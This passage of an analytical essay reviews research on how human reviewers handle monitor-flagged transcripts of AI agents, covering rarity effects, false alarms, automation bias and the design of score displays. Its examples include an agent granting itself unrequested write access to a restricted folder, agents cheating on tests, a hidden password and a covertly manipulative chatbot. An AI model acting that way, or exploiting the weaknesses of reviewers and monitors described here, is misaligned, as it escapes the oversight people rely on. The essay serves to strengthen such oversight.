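The share of people who came away believing the description they had read was 88% for the caring description, 79% for the neutral one and 44% for the malicious one. People who had read the caring description also rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly. The effects were larger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, so they depended partly on the system itself.

MIT News suggests that people may try to see the good in AI, as they do in other people. Another possible explanation for the gap between 88% and 44% is that the participants were responding to evidence. The chatbot wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and half an hour of ordinary supportive conversation fits the caring description quite well and the malicious one badly. The experiment would also need a chatbot that really was manipulative to show whether people give up a favourable description as readily as an unfavourable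 one.

Participants' behavior also changed the evidence. Those who believed the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly, so their conversations diverged further from other participants' over time. A reviewer reading a finished transcript can't affect the agent's replies this way, but the engineer who has worked with the agent all week can, and the reviewer may well ask that engineer whether the permission change was reasonable.

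If the study's result applies to the 0.2 score, a reviewer who has heard that the model is the company's best-aligned yet will tend to see an honest repair. A warning that the model might be deceptive would persuade fewer people. It isn't clear which of the two weights such descriptions affect. The reviewer might start with a lower prior, which a reputation for good behaviour can justify, or they might read the suspicious line in the transcript differently because they think this model wouldn't mean it that way. A reviewer who does both counts their trust twice. Suppose trust has already lowered the prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the line is ten times more common in bad sessions. The probability that the session is bad should then be about 0.1%, but a reviewer whose trust also makes them treat that ratio as 2 will put it at about 0.02%.

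### Warnings about an agent that deserves them

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Some used an interface called DISARM, which labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the relevant wording and explained the hidden incentive it might serve. The others saw only the conversation.

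People who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the belief the model was promoting. They also rated the model as less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned. Any trust they had in an ordinary advice chatbot wasn't strong enough to make them ignore the warnings. This suggests that a reviewer who trusts a model could still change their mind about it after a flag, provided the flag shows which lines caused it and why they matter.

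DISARM's users received repeated warnings with reasons attached, and could check each one against the message in front of them. A score of 0.2 alone gives a reviewer much less to go on. All 488 participants also talked to a manipulative model, never an innocent one, so a system that made people suspicious of everything would have scored just as well. In a queue where eleven flags in twelve are false alarms, a reviewer also has to be able to reject a warning.

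These studies also differ from the review of agents in what people have to judge. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) observes that most research on trust in AI concerns systems that recommend or inform. When an agent modifies a file, people also have to decide whether it should have acted at all. An engineer might rightly trust the agent's judgement that the deployment script needed write access to the folder without thinking that the agent was entitled to grant that access.

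## Experiments with rare targets and unreliable alarms

A reviewer has to search dozens of pages for something that usually isn't there, then decide whether to act. Psychologists have studied this kind of work by asking people to look for rare targets and by giving them alarms that are often false.

### Misses rise as targets become rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people often miss things simply because those things are rare. Their participants searched artificial images of baggage for targets. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

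*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which about half the trials had a target with one in which targets were rarer, usually 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people's response criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). If criteria follow a bell curve, the average person looking for rare targets is stricter than about 96% of people looking for common ones. Discriminability changed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which is consistent with no change.

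The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

A reviewer affected in this way would find the permission change in the deployment-script case as odd as anyone else would, but would need it to look odder before escalating it.

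Researchers think rarity also makes people stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which over a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they never looked at. Stopping early can look like a stricter criterion because it reduces both hits and false alarms. Suppose a searcher with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% starts giving up on 30% of cases before reaching the relevant part, and answers "no" to those. The rates fall to 63% and 7%. By the formulas in the first section, c rises from 0 to 0.57, but d′ also falls, from 2.6 to 1.8. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in d′, so early quitting probably isn't the main cause in most of these experiments. It could matter more with transcripts, because they take far longer to read than a picture takes to search.

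The effect did not appear in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, where neither experts nor novices missed more lesions when the lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Reviewers might likewise notice blatant misconduct however rare it is, but any misconduct in a transcript that scores 0.2 is seldom blatant.

### The same mammograms in a clinic and a laboratory

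Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half showing cancer, to a hospital's screening workflow. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The additions raised the share of women with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

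| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but the difference in misses was statistically significant. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist. So the signs of cancer were visible in all 15.

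These rates give a c of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were stricter in the clinic. But d′ was also lower there, at about 1.4 rather than 1.8. If only the criterion had changed, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of cancers at the clinic's false-alarm rate of 20%, but they missed 30%. They may have missed the rest because they stopped searching earlier, but the difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases.

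The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. But a false alarm there would have meant recalling a healthy woman, while in the laboratory it did no harm. A radiologist who took this into account would require stronger evidence to flag a case in the clinic, even if cancer were equally common in both settings.

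Evans and colleagues studied cancers as a group, but a particular kind of target can be much rarer than targets overall. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players search for illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A monitoring queue could contain targets this rare even if 8% of its flags were real. If one in 60 of those real cases involved an agent hiding a password for later use, such cases would make up about 0.13% of all flags.

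### How strict a reviewer should be

Some of this strictness is correct, because the ideal criterion depends on how rare bad cases are and on how harmful each kind of error is (see the theory section). People go wrong if they adjust for rarity but not for how harmful a miss is.

The reviewer from the theory section has a d′ of 2 and receives 109 flagged transcripts, nine of them bad. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless escalation, the reviewer should escalate about 90% of the bad transcripts and 24% of the good ones. A reviewer who treats the two errors as equally bad will escalate about 42% of the bad transcripts and 1% of the good ones. This second reviewer is right in 94% of cases, compared with 77% for the first, but dismisses about five of the nine bad transcripts.

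People respond to the value of finding a rare target, but perhaps not enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones did. When reward and rarity had opposite effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

### Categories that widen

Other experiments have found that people become less strict about what counts as a target when targets become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple.

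The effect persisted when the students knew that blue dots would become rarer, and when the researchers asked them to judge consistently. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students weakened the effect but didn't remove it. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer ambiguous dots blue.

In another of these experiments, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. This task is closer to reviewing transcripts because it involved reading and applying a rule. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it was a remedy for itching, and record their reactions. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones.

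If reviewers behaved like these students, they would become more likely to escalate modest cases when serious misconduct became rarer. Suppose a company fixes a training fault that had made its agents cheat openly on tests. Reviewers who used to ignore small unrequested permission changes might start to call them misconduct. The number of escalations could then stay the same even though the agents' behaviour had improved.

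The ethics-board students had much less to read than a reviewer does, since the proposals averaged about 25 words. They also lost nothing by rejecting a proposal, while a reviewer who escalates a case may have to justify it to a busy colleague.

### Why feedback changes the direction

Levari's students never learned whether their answers were right, whereas participants in many experiments on rare targets are told after every answer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this difference explains the conflict. Online workers judged coloured dots with and without feedback, and in each condition the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Workers became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback and less strict when they didn't. In a pilot, the shift was 1.2 standard deviations with feedback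 and 0.6 in the opposite direction without it.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep something steady, and that feedback changes what they can track. Suppose someone misses 10% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of non-targets. The table shows that person's results for 100 items.

| | 50 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 50 | 18 |
| Misses | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 5 | 9 |

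Without feedback, this person notices only that they are saying "yes" less often. They may suspect they have become too strict and start saying "yes" to doubtful items. With feedback, they see that nine of their ten errors are false alarms, so they become stricter.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) repeated the test with a medical task, which was to recognise abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. It compared 25 novices with 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists. The next table compares the results with those of the online workers, who also did a version of the task with shapes.

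| People and task | Fall in the share of targets | With feedback after each answer | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, coloured dots | 50% to 10% | Stricter | Less strict |
| Online workers, shapes | 50% to 10% | Stricter | Less strict, unless they had done the feedback part first |
| Novices, blood cells | 50% to 20% | Stricter | No reliable change |
| Professionals, blood cells | 50% to 20% | Stricter, but less so than novices | No reliable change |

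The low-prevalence effect has appeared in both professionals and novices, but the evidence that people widen a category comes mostly from students and online workers making simple judgements. The 2025 study suggests that people are most likely to widen a category when they get no feedback, don't know how common targets are, and have no clear standard for what counts as a target.

The blood-cell professionals were also strict from the start. When half the cells were abnormal, those who began without feedback had a c of 0.37, compared with 0.04 for the novices. The researchers suggest that the professionals brought this habit from jobs where abnormal cells are less common, although the researchers didn't know how common such cells were there.

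People can also stay strict after the conditions that made them strict have changed. Novices who had just finished the feedback part, in which abnormal cells had become rare, judged 120 cells without feedback. Half of these cells were abnormal, but the novices' c averaged 0.89 and did not fall as they went on. A reviewer who moves from a queue where problems are rare to one for a riskier agent might also stay too strict.

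### Which verdicts a reviewer hears

Transcript reviewers usually get feedback on the cases they escalate, because somebody investigates those cases, but they never get any on most of the flags they dismiss. Neither kind of experiment gives participants feedback in this way.

In the example with 109 flags, the better reviewer escalates 24 good transcripts and eight bad ones, and dismisses one bad one. If only escalated transcripts get verdicts, the reviewer learns of the 24 false alarms but not the miss. By Lyu and colleagues' account, this should make the reviewer stricter about what they escalate. They then escalate less and receive fewer verdicts, which makes it harder to discover that they have become too strict.

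However, feedback that arrives days later may have less influence. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each trial increased the shift by about one standard deviation, while summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect. All the evidence on summaries came from one publication.

Reviewers who know that misconduct is rare don't need feedback to become strict about what they call misconduct. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' clinic weren't told right away when they missed a cancer, but they knew from their work that few of the women they screened had cancer. Staff at an AI company similarly learn that misconduct is rare from their training or from closing hundreds of harmless flags.

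Like Levari's students, reviewers lack a clear standard. Reasonable engineers can disagree about whether a request to repair a script covers a change to its permissions. But unlike reviewers, who expect misconduct to be rare, the students didn't start out expecting few unethical proposals. A reviewer in an ordinary queue is therefore probably more likely to count too little as misconduct than too much. New reviewers may be an exception. If half their practice cases were bad and they get no verdicts on real cases, the sudden shortage of bad cases could make them escalate too much for a while. None of these experiments tested how people respond when they get verdicts only on the cases they escalate, and none used anything as long as a transcript.

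### Answering alarms as often as they are true

In most of these experiments, people searched without help, whereas a reviewer sees a transcript only because a monitor has flagged it, and most flags are false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, tested how the share of warnings that are true affects how quickly people respond. People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to later alarms, and may stop responding.

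Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to either all of the alarms or none.

Ellerby and Tunney explain in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* that people also match probabilities in other tasks, even though this lowers their total reward. Suppose a light turns red 70% of the time and green 30%, at random. Someone who always predicts red is right 70% of the time, but someone who predicts red 70% of the time and green 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

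Matching can lead to far greater losses with alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 flags are true, a needless review counts as a loss of 1 unit, and the reviewer cannot tell the flags apart before opening them.

| Flags opened | True flags missed | Needless reviews | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10%, at random | 9 | 9 | 54 | 9,009 |
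| None | 10 | 0 | 50 | 10,000 |

If r is the share of flags opened and B is the cost of a miss, the total cost is

90r + 10B(1 − r)

This is a straight line in r, so the loss is always lowest when the reviewer opens either all the flags or none. Opening all is better when a miss is worse than nine needless reviews. Matching is never better than both of these extremes, and when a miss is as bad as 1,000 needless reviews, matching produces about a hundred times the loss of opening everything.

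The participants had no such way to tell alarms apart, since Bartlett and McCarley list this experiment among those in which people couldn't examine the raw data. A reviewer of AI transcripts can read what was flagged. Suppose 100 transcripts are flagged and ten of them are bad. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who reads them all and escalates the ten that look worst will catch about six of the bad cases, compared with one if the reviewer picks at random. This still misses about four bad cases, so a 10% true-alarm rate doesn't make 10% the right share to escalate.

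### Compliance and reliance

In his research on warnings, Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting when it is silent. A driver who brakes at a collision warning is complying, and one who stops checking the road because there has been no warning is relying.

False alarms can make people rely less on a system's silence as well as comply less with its alarms, even though silence is wrong only when the system misses a danger. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 undergraduates do a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a simulated system. When the aid was prone to false alarms, the students complied less with its alarms and relied less on its silence. When it was prone to misses, they seemed only to rely less on its silence. The aid prone to false alarms also harmed their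 overall performance more.

For reviewers at an AI company, compliance means taking a flag seriously, and reliance means leaving unflagged transcripts unread. Reviewers can't read everything, so they have little choice but to rely on the monitor. Many false alarms may therefore make them take flags less seriously without making them check more unflagged transcripts.

A score of 0.2 can also blur the distinction between an alarm and an all-clear. The flag is an alarm because the transcript crossed the company's threshold. But a reviewer who trusts the monitor may take the low score to mean that the agent is probably innocent, and dismiss the case.

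### Doing worse than the aid alone

Bartlett and McCarley measured how much people gain from an accurate aid. In three experiments, adults recruited at an Australian university looked at images made of orange and blue dots, split about 52% to 48%, and judged which colour was more common. In the aided part, they saw an automated aid's answer before each image. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time and they were free to disagree with it. After every trial, participants learned whether their own answer was right.

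| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone | About 84% |
| Person with the aid | About 90% |
| Aid alone | 93% |
| Person and aid combined ideally | About 96% |

The aid raised people's sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 to 0.58 in the three experiments, but ideally combining its judgments with their own would have raised it by about another 1.0. People would have done better by copying the aid every time. The gain was about the same whether or not the aid also rated the strength of its evidence, and a points system for correct answers made little difference.

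The researchers compared the results with seven models of how people might use an aid. Overall performance came closest to probability matching, in which a person accepts the aid's answer on a random 93% of trials and uses their own judgement on the rest. But that model didn't fit people's response criteria, meaning how much evidence they needed before saying "orange". They needed less after the aid said "orange" than after it said "blue", but the difference was only about half the ideal size.

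With a d′ of 2 and the costs used above, a reviewer whose criterion moved only halfway from the right level for an average transcript to the right level for a flagged one would escalate about 57% of the bad flagged transcripts, compared with 90% if it moved all the way. The halfway shift was found in a task in which both answers were equally common, whereas misconduct is very rare, so the true figure could be quite different.

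People also underuse aids in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the finding with simulated security screening, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that aided performance was again close to what the least efficient models predict. The chest X-ray experiment described earlier suggests that professionals underuse aids too, since its radiologists gave an AI's evidence about a quarter of the proper weight.

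Underusing an aid does little harm if the aid is poor. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and only the two better ones improved people's performance. The 60% aid has a d′ of about 0.5. Combining it perfectly with a person whose d′ is 2 would raise d′ only to about 2.06, so that person loses almost nothing by ignoring it. A perfect combination with the 96% aid would reach about 4.0, so the same person would lose far more by ignoring that aid.

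People may find it easier to combine their judgement with another person's than with an automated aid's. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid used the available information much less efficiently than pairs of people did. The Stockholm screening panel also recalled more women when a second radiologist shared the first one's suspicion than when the AI did. If reviewers of AI agents are similar, a colleague's remark that the permission change looks odd may influence them more than a score of 0.2 from a monitor with a better record.

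## Experiments on how a score is shown

A company can change what reviewers see more easily than how they reason. It could show a score of 0.2 as a number, a colour, the word "low" or a count of past cases. It could show the score before or after the transcript, with or without the line that caused it. Researchers have compared many of these options in simulated control rooms, hospitals and assessments of violent patients, but not with transcripts of AI agents.

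### Graded alarms and the lowest grade

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a graded alarm, which showed how likely a problem was instead of only sounding or staying silent. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. The graded alarm could help them divide their attention between the two tasks, and it didn't necessarily add to their mental load. But only four people took part, and the graded alarm was better than a yes-or-no alarm only when the work was demanding.

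Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test with 60 participants. Participants operated a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies and decided whether to repair containers that an automatic check had flagged. For half of them, the alarm had a single red light. For the other half, it showed red for faults and amber for containers whose contents were "possibly" out of range. Both versions raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, and 52 of these were amber in the two-color version. Some participants could also click to see data that settled whether a container was faulty.

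| What participants did | Single red light | Amber | Red in the graded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to check: repaired | About 70% | 31% | 99% |
| Could check: checked first | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Could check: repaired at once | 1% | 1% | 63% |

Participants ignored about two thirds of the amber alerts when they had no other information, but checked nearly all of them when one click gave a definite answer, so the amber label alone didn't lead people to dismiss alerts. Reading a transcript takes far longer than a click and often leaves some doubt, so reviewers might be less careful with low scores than the participants who could check were with amber alerts.

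Grading reduced wrong decisions only for people who couldn't check. For the others, it saved time, which they spent on ordering supplies.

A later experiment from the same laboratory split the alerts into three grades, in which 18%, 50% and 88% of alerts were true. Participants couldn't check whether an alert was true. Ten of the 14 people with the three-grade alarm ignored at least nine in ten of the lowest-grade alerts, so they treated that grade almost like an all-clear. The best results came from a yes-or-no alarm with a fairly high threshold. It missed more faults than the graded alarms did, but people acted on every alert it raised, so the people and the alarm together missed fewer.

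In both experiments, participants lost two points for a missed fault and two for a needless repair, so ignoring an alert that was 18% likely to be true was the right choice. In the earlier investigation example, a miss is much worse than a needless investigation, so an 18% chance of misconduct calls for an investigation. Neither experiment tested whether people would still ignore the lowest grade when a miss is that much worse. A company could try naming the lowest grade after what the reviewer should do, such as "read the marked lines", instead of "low".

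### Severity tiers in prescribing

Hospitals often grade alerts by the severity of the possible harm rather than its likelihood. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals whose software checked for the same drug interactions. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other didn't. Over a year, the two systems raised 71,350 alerts.

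| Alerts that prescribers accepted | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The hospital with tiers used "hard stops" to block orders that triggered the most severe alerts, so the 100% acceptance rate doesn't show that the label persuaded anyone. The moderately severe alerts are more informative. Prescribers accepted nearly three times as many of them at the hospital with tiers, but the two hospitals may also have differed in their staff, patients or habits.

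Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles and excluded hard stops because they wanted to know how prescribers respond when they are free to choose. Sorting alerts into tiers, adding shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for overrides didn't appear to raise acceptance. Only matching alerts to people's roles seemed to help, for example by sending some alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber.

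Prescribers accepted an average of 39% of the advice that interrupted them in pop-up windows and 62% of the advice that reached them in other ways. The 62% figure comes from only seven studies, four of which involved pharmacists. The pharmacists may have discarded irrelevant alerts before speaking to anyone. If so, prescribers accepted more of the advice partly because it was better, not only because a colleague delivered it.

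Reviewers can also disregard a severe label. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, an evaluation at a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe". Most of those overrides may have been reasonable, since pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. Nearly half of the alerts concerned one combination of blood-thinning drugs. Outside hospitals, clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

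A monitoring company could show severity separately from probability, so that a 0.2 for exposed customer records looks different from a 0.2 for exposed test images. Reviewers might respond to the difference at first, but the hospital evaluation suggests they would stop if nearly all flags in the top severity tier were false.

To compare two versions of a flag, the companies would also have to measure both which button reviewers pressed and what they did afterwards. Three studies in the review counted acceptance both from clicks in the alert window and from later changes to the prescription, and the second method found about twice as much acceptance on average. However, Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases in which the prescriber had promised it.

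### Percentages, counts and labels

Psychologists and psychiatrists who assess violent patients often have to act on modest probabilities. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, found that a patient seemed much more dangerous when the risk of violence was given as "2 out of 10" than when it was given as "20%". According to *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital when told that 20 out of 100 such patients would be violent than when told that violence was 20% likely. The proposed explanation is that a count makes people picture the patients who do harm.

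Both formats express the same risk, so the finding shows that clinicians were inconsistent, but not which group made better decisions. Showing the risk as a count might help reviewers who underreact to modest scores, but it could alarm those who already overreact.

Slovic and colleagues also found that clinicians gave lower probability estimates when the answer scale had more room for small probabilities, and that training didn't remove the effect. A company that asks reviewers how probable misconduct is will face an extreme form of this problem. On a slider that moves in steps of ten percentage points, a reviewer who believes the chance is 0.1% must choose between 0% and 10%, which is a hundred times too high.

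Counts can also show where a probability comes from. For example, reviewers could be told that among 10,000 transcripts, the monitor flags nine bad ones and about 100 good ones. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. Showing them might stop reviewers from ignoring the base rate or counting it twice. The experiments on violence didn't test this, because they compared only two ways of writing the final probability.

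A label can affect reviewers' decisions even when they can also see the number. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The display showed an AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage and marked every finding at 60% or above with a red triangle. Radiologists who saw this from the start reported 20% of the findings with AI confidence just below 60% and 48% of those just above.

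The triangle probably didn't cause the whole jump. Other radiologists had to answer before they saw the AI's output and rarely changed their answers afterwards, yet the share they reported also rose, from 25% to 40%. The findings just above the line may have been easier to see. The remaining difference of about 13 percentage points is a better estimate of the triangle's effect on those who saw it from the start.

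By the same logic, a reviewer might dismiss a transcript scored 0.2 more readily if the score also had a green "low" label. This is an inference, since the experiment tested a warning mark and not a reassuring one.

### Judging before or after the AI

The veterinary experiment mainly tested the effect of when radiologists saw the AI's output. Eleven of them saw it together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional answer first, then saw the output and could revise their answer.

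Participants changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI.

| | Saw the AI's output at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct overall | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*For the findings on which radiologists were least likely to disagree with one another.

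Seeing the AI's output from the start seemed to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the overall difference was very small. The AI alone was correct 94% of the time, so both groups would have done better by copying it. Answering before seeing the output didn't take noticeably longer. For findings that needed urgent care, the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with a flag (67% and 65%), perhaps because they looked harder at these either way.

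The radiologists could also say they would want a colleague's opinion, the experiment's closest equivalent to escalation. When they saw something the AI hadn't flagged, they asked for one in 11% of cases if they had seen the AI's output immediately and 6% if they had given their own answer first. When the AI had flagged something they didn't see, the figures were 2% and 1%. They were more willing to consult someone about their own suspicions than about the AI's flags, which fits the behaviour of the Stockholm screening panel.

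In a more recent experiment, people revised their first judgement more readily. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a 2026 study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI's suggested grades. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one grade. Readers followed the altered suggestion in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own decision. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first reading for it in 33.9% of cases.

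With 180 cases in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The revision rate may be high because moving a mammogram by one grade is a smaller change than reversing a yes-or-no answer. The veterinary radiologists also had to go back through 33 answers they had just finished, which may have discouraged them from revising.

Earlier experiments with laypeople, which Fogliato and colleagues summarise, also had mixed results. In one, making people answer before seeing the AI's advice improved their predictions slightly. In another it made no difference, and in a third people followed the AI's wrong advice less often.

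Some screening programmes already have readers look at each image before they see the AI's marks. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which Conti, Capetti and colleagues describe in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, readers looked at each mammogram without the marks and then with them. The AI group had 244 cancers detected, compared with 203 in the standard screening group, and nearly half the reading workload was eliminated. But the AI also decided how many radiologists read each examination, and no group saw the marks first, so the trial can't show whether the order helped.

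Having reviewers estimate how suspicious a flagged transcript is before they see its score lets the company compare each reviewer's estimates before and after, and see how much weight the reviewer gave the score. However, the first estimate isn't fully independent, because a reviewer who opens a transcript from the queue already knows that the monitor flagged it.

Reviewers may also settle on an answer and then ignore the score, as the veterinary radiologists mostly ignored the AI. That would be harmful in the earlier example, where the monitor was better than the reviewer at telling bad transcripts from good ones. Fogliato and colleagues suggest instead showing people the AI's output at once but requiring them to write down their reasons if they reject a confident result on a critical finding. They didn't test this, and requiring reasons didn't appear to increase acceptance in the hospital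 review.

### Pointing to the evidence

In the final round of Pesapane's experiment, the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation in the form of a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows which parts of the image most influenced the AI. The share of altered suggestions that they followed fell by about half, to 17.8% when the suggestion came first and 17.2% when it came second. On mammograms with unaltered suggestions, accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% without either. The heatmaps seem to have improved the radiologists' judgement, because if they had only increased agreement with the AI, the radiologists would have followed more of the wrong suggestions.

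The experiment may make heatmaps look more useful than they are. Every reader used them last, after gaining practice in two earlier rounds. The researchers had also altered the grades. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, a heatmap could have shown nothing alarming next to an alarming grade, and readers could have noticed the mismatch. When an AI makes a mistake of its own, the same error affects both its grade and its heatmap, so the two may agree. In addition, half the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in real screening, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

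Other studies suggest that marks on an image have a clearer effect on where people look than on what they decide. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading screening mammograms. Hall (2025) reports in *Mammography Study* that with AI support, the radiologists looked longer at the areas with lesions, and their AUROC, which measures how well they ranked the mammograms by suspicion, rose by 4%. But there was no detectable difference in the share of cancers they caught or the share of healthy women they cleared.

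Marks can also draw attention away from unmarked places. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. These are the readers mentioned earlier, who missed many more cancers when the AI failed to mark them. Extra marks also took time. AuntMinnie reports that the readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. If a monitor highlights the permission change, a reviewer may skip the later lines in which the agent copies files out of the folder.

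Expertise seems to affect how useful the marks are. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which doctors received advice on chest X-rays, sometimes with marks on the image. The marks produced a statistically significant improvement only among doctors who weren't radiologists. Similarly, highlighting a command might help a new reviewer who might never find it otherwise, but add little for an engineer who knows the deployment system.

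None of these studies tested written reasons from a language model. A heatmap only marks a location, but a monitor can write a fluent argument that the permission change was sinister, and the argument may sound just as good when the monitor is wrong. The DISARM warnings did include reasons, but that experiment had no innocent chatbot. To learn whether written reasons improve reviewers' judgement or only make them agree with the monitor more often, a company would need to show them good and bad transcripts, some with wrong scores, and count how often they flag good transcripts and clear bad ones.

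### One flag shown two ways

The simplest version of the flag on the deployment-script session gives the reviewer one line:

> Suspicion score: 0.2

A fuller version, with invented figures, might read:

> This transcript has a suspicion score of 0.2. Full checks of the last 400 transcripts with about this score found misconduct in 8. The lines to compare are the engineer's request to repair the script and the command that gave the script's account write access to a restricted folder. This agent had 3 earlier flags in its last 300 sessions. Reviewers dismissed all 3, one of them after checking the access logs.

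Experiments on other kinds of work are relevant to the first three parts of the table below. The only evidence about the earlier flags comes from hospital logs.

| Part of the flag | What researchers have tested | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | Fogliato and colleagues showed radiologists a percentage and found that a warning mark had an effect of its own | That a "low" label would make reviewers dismiss more |
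| Past rate at this score | Slovic and colleagues found that counts seemed riskier to clinicians than percentages | That a past rate would lead reviewers to better decisions |
| Lines to compare | Pesapane's readers followed fewer wrong suggestions when they had heatmaps | That quoted lines would do the same for a long text |
| Earlier flags | Hospital logs show that doctors tend to repeat an earlier override, but they don't test a display of past alerts | That a history would help reviewers combine weak evidence |

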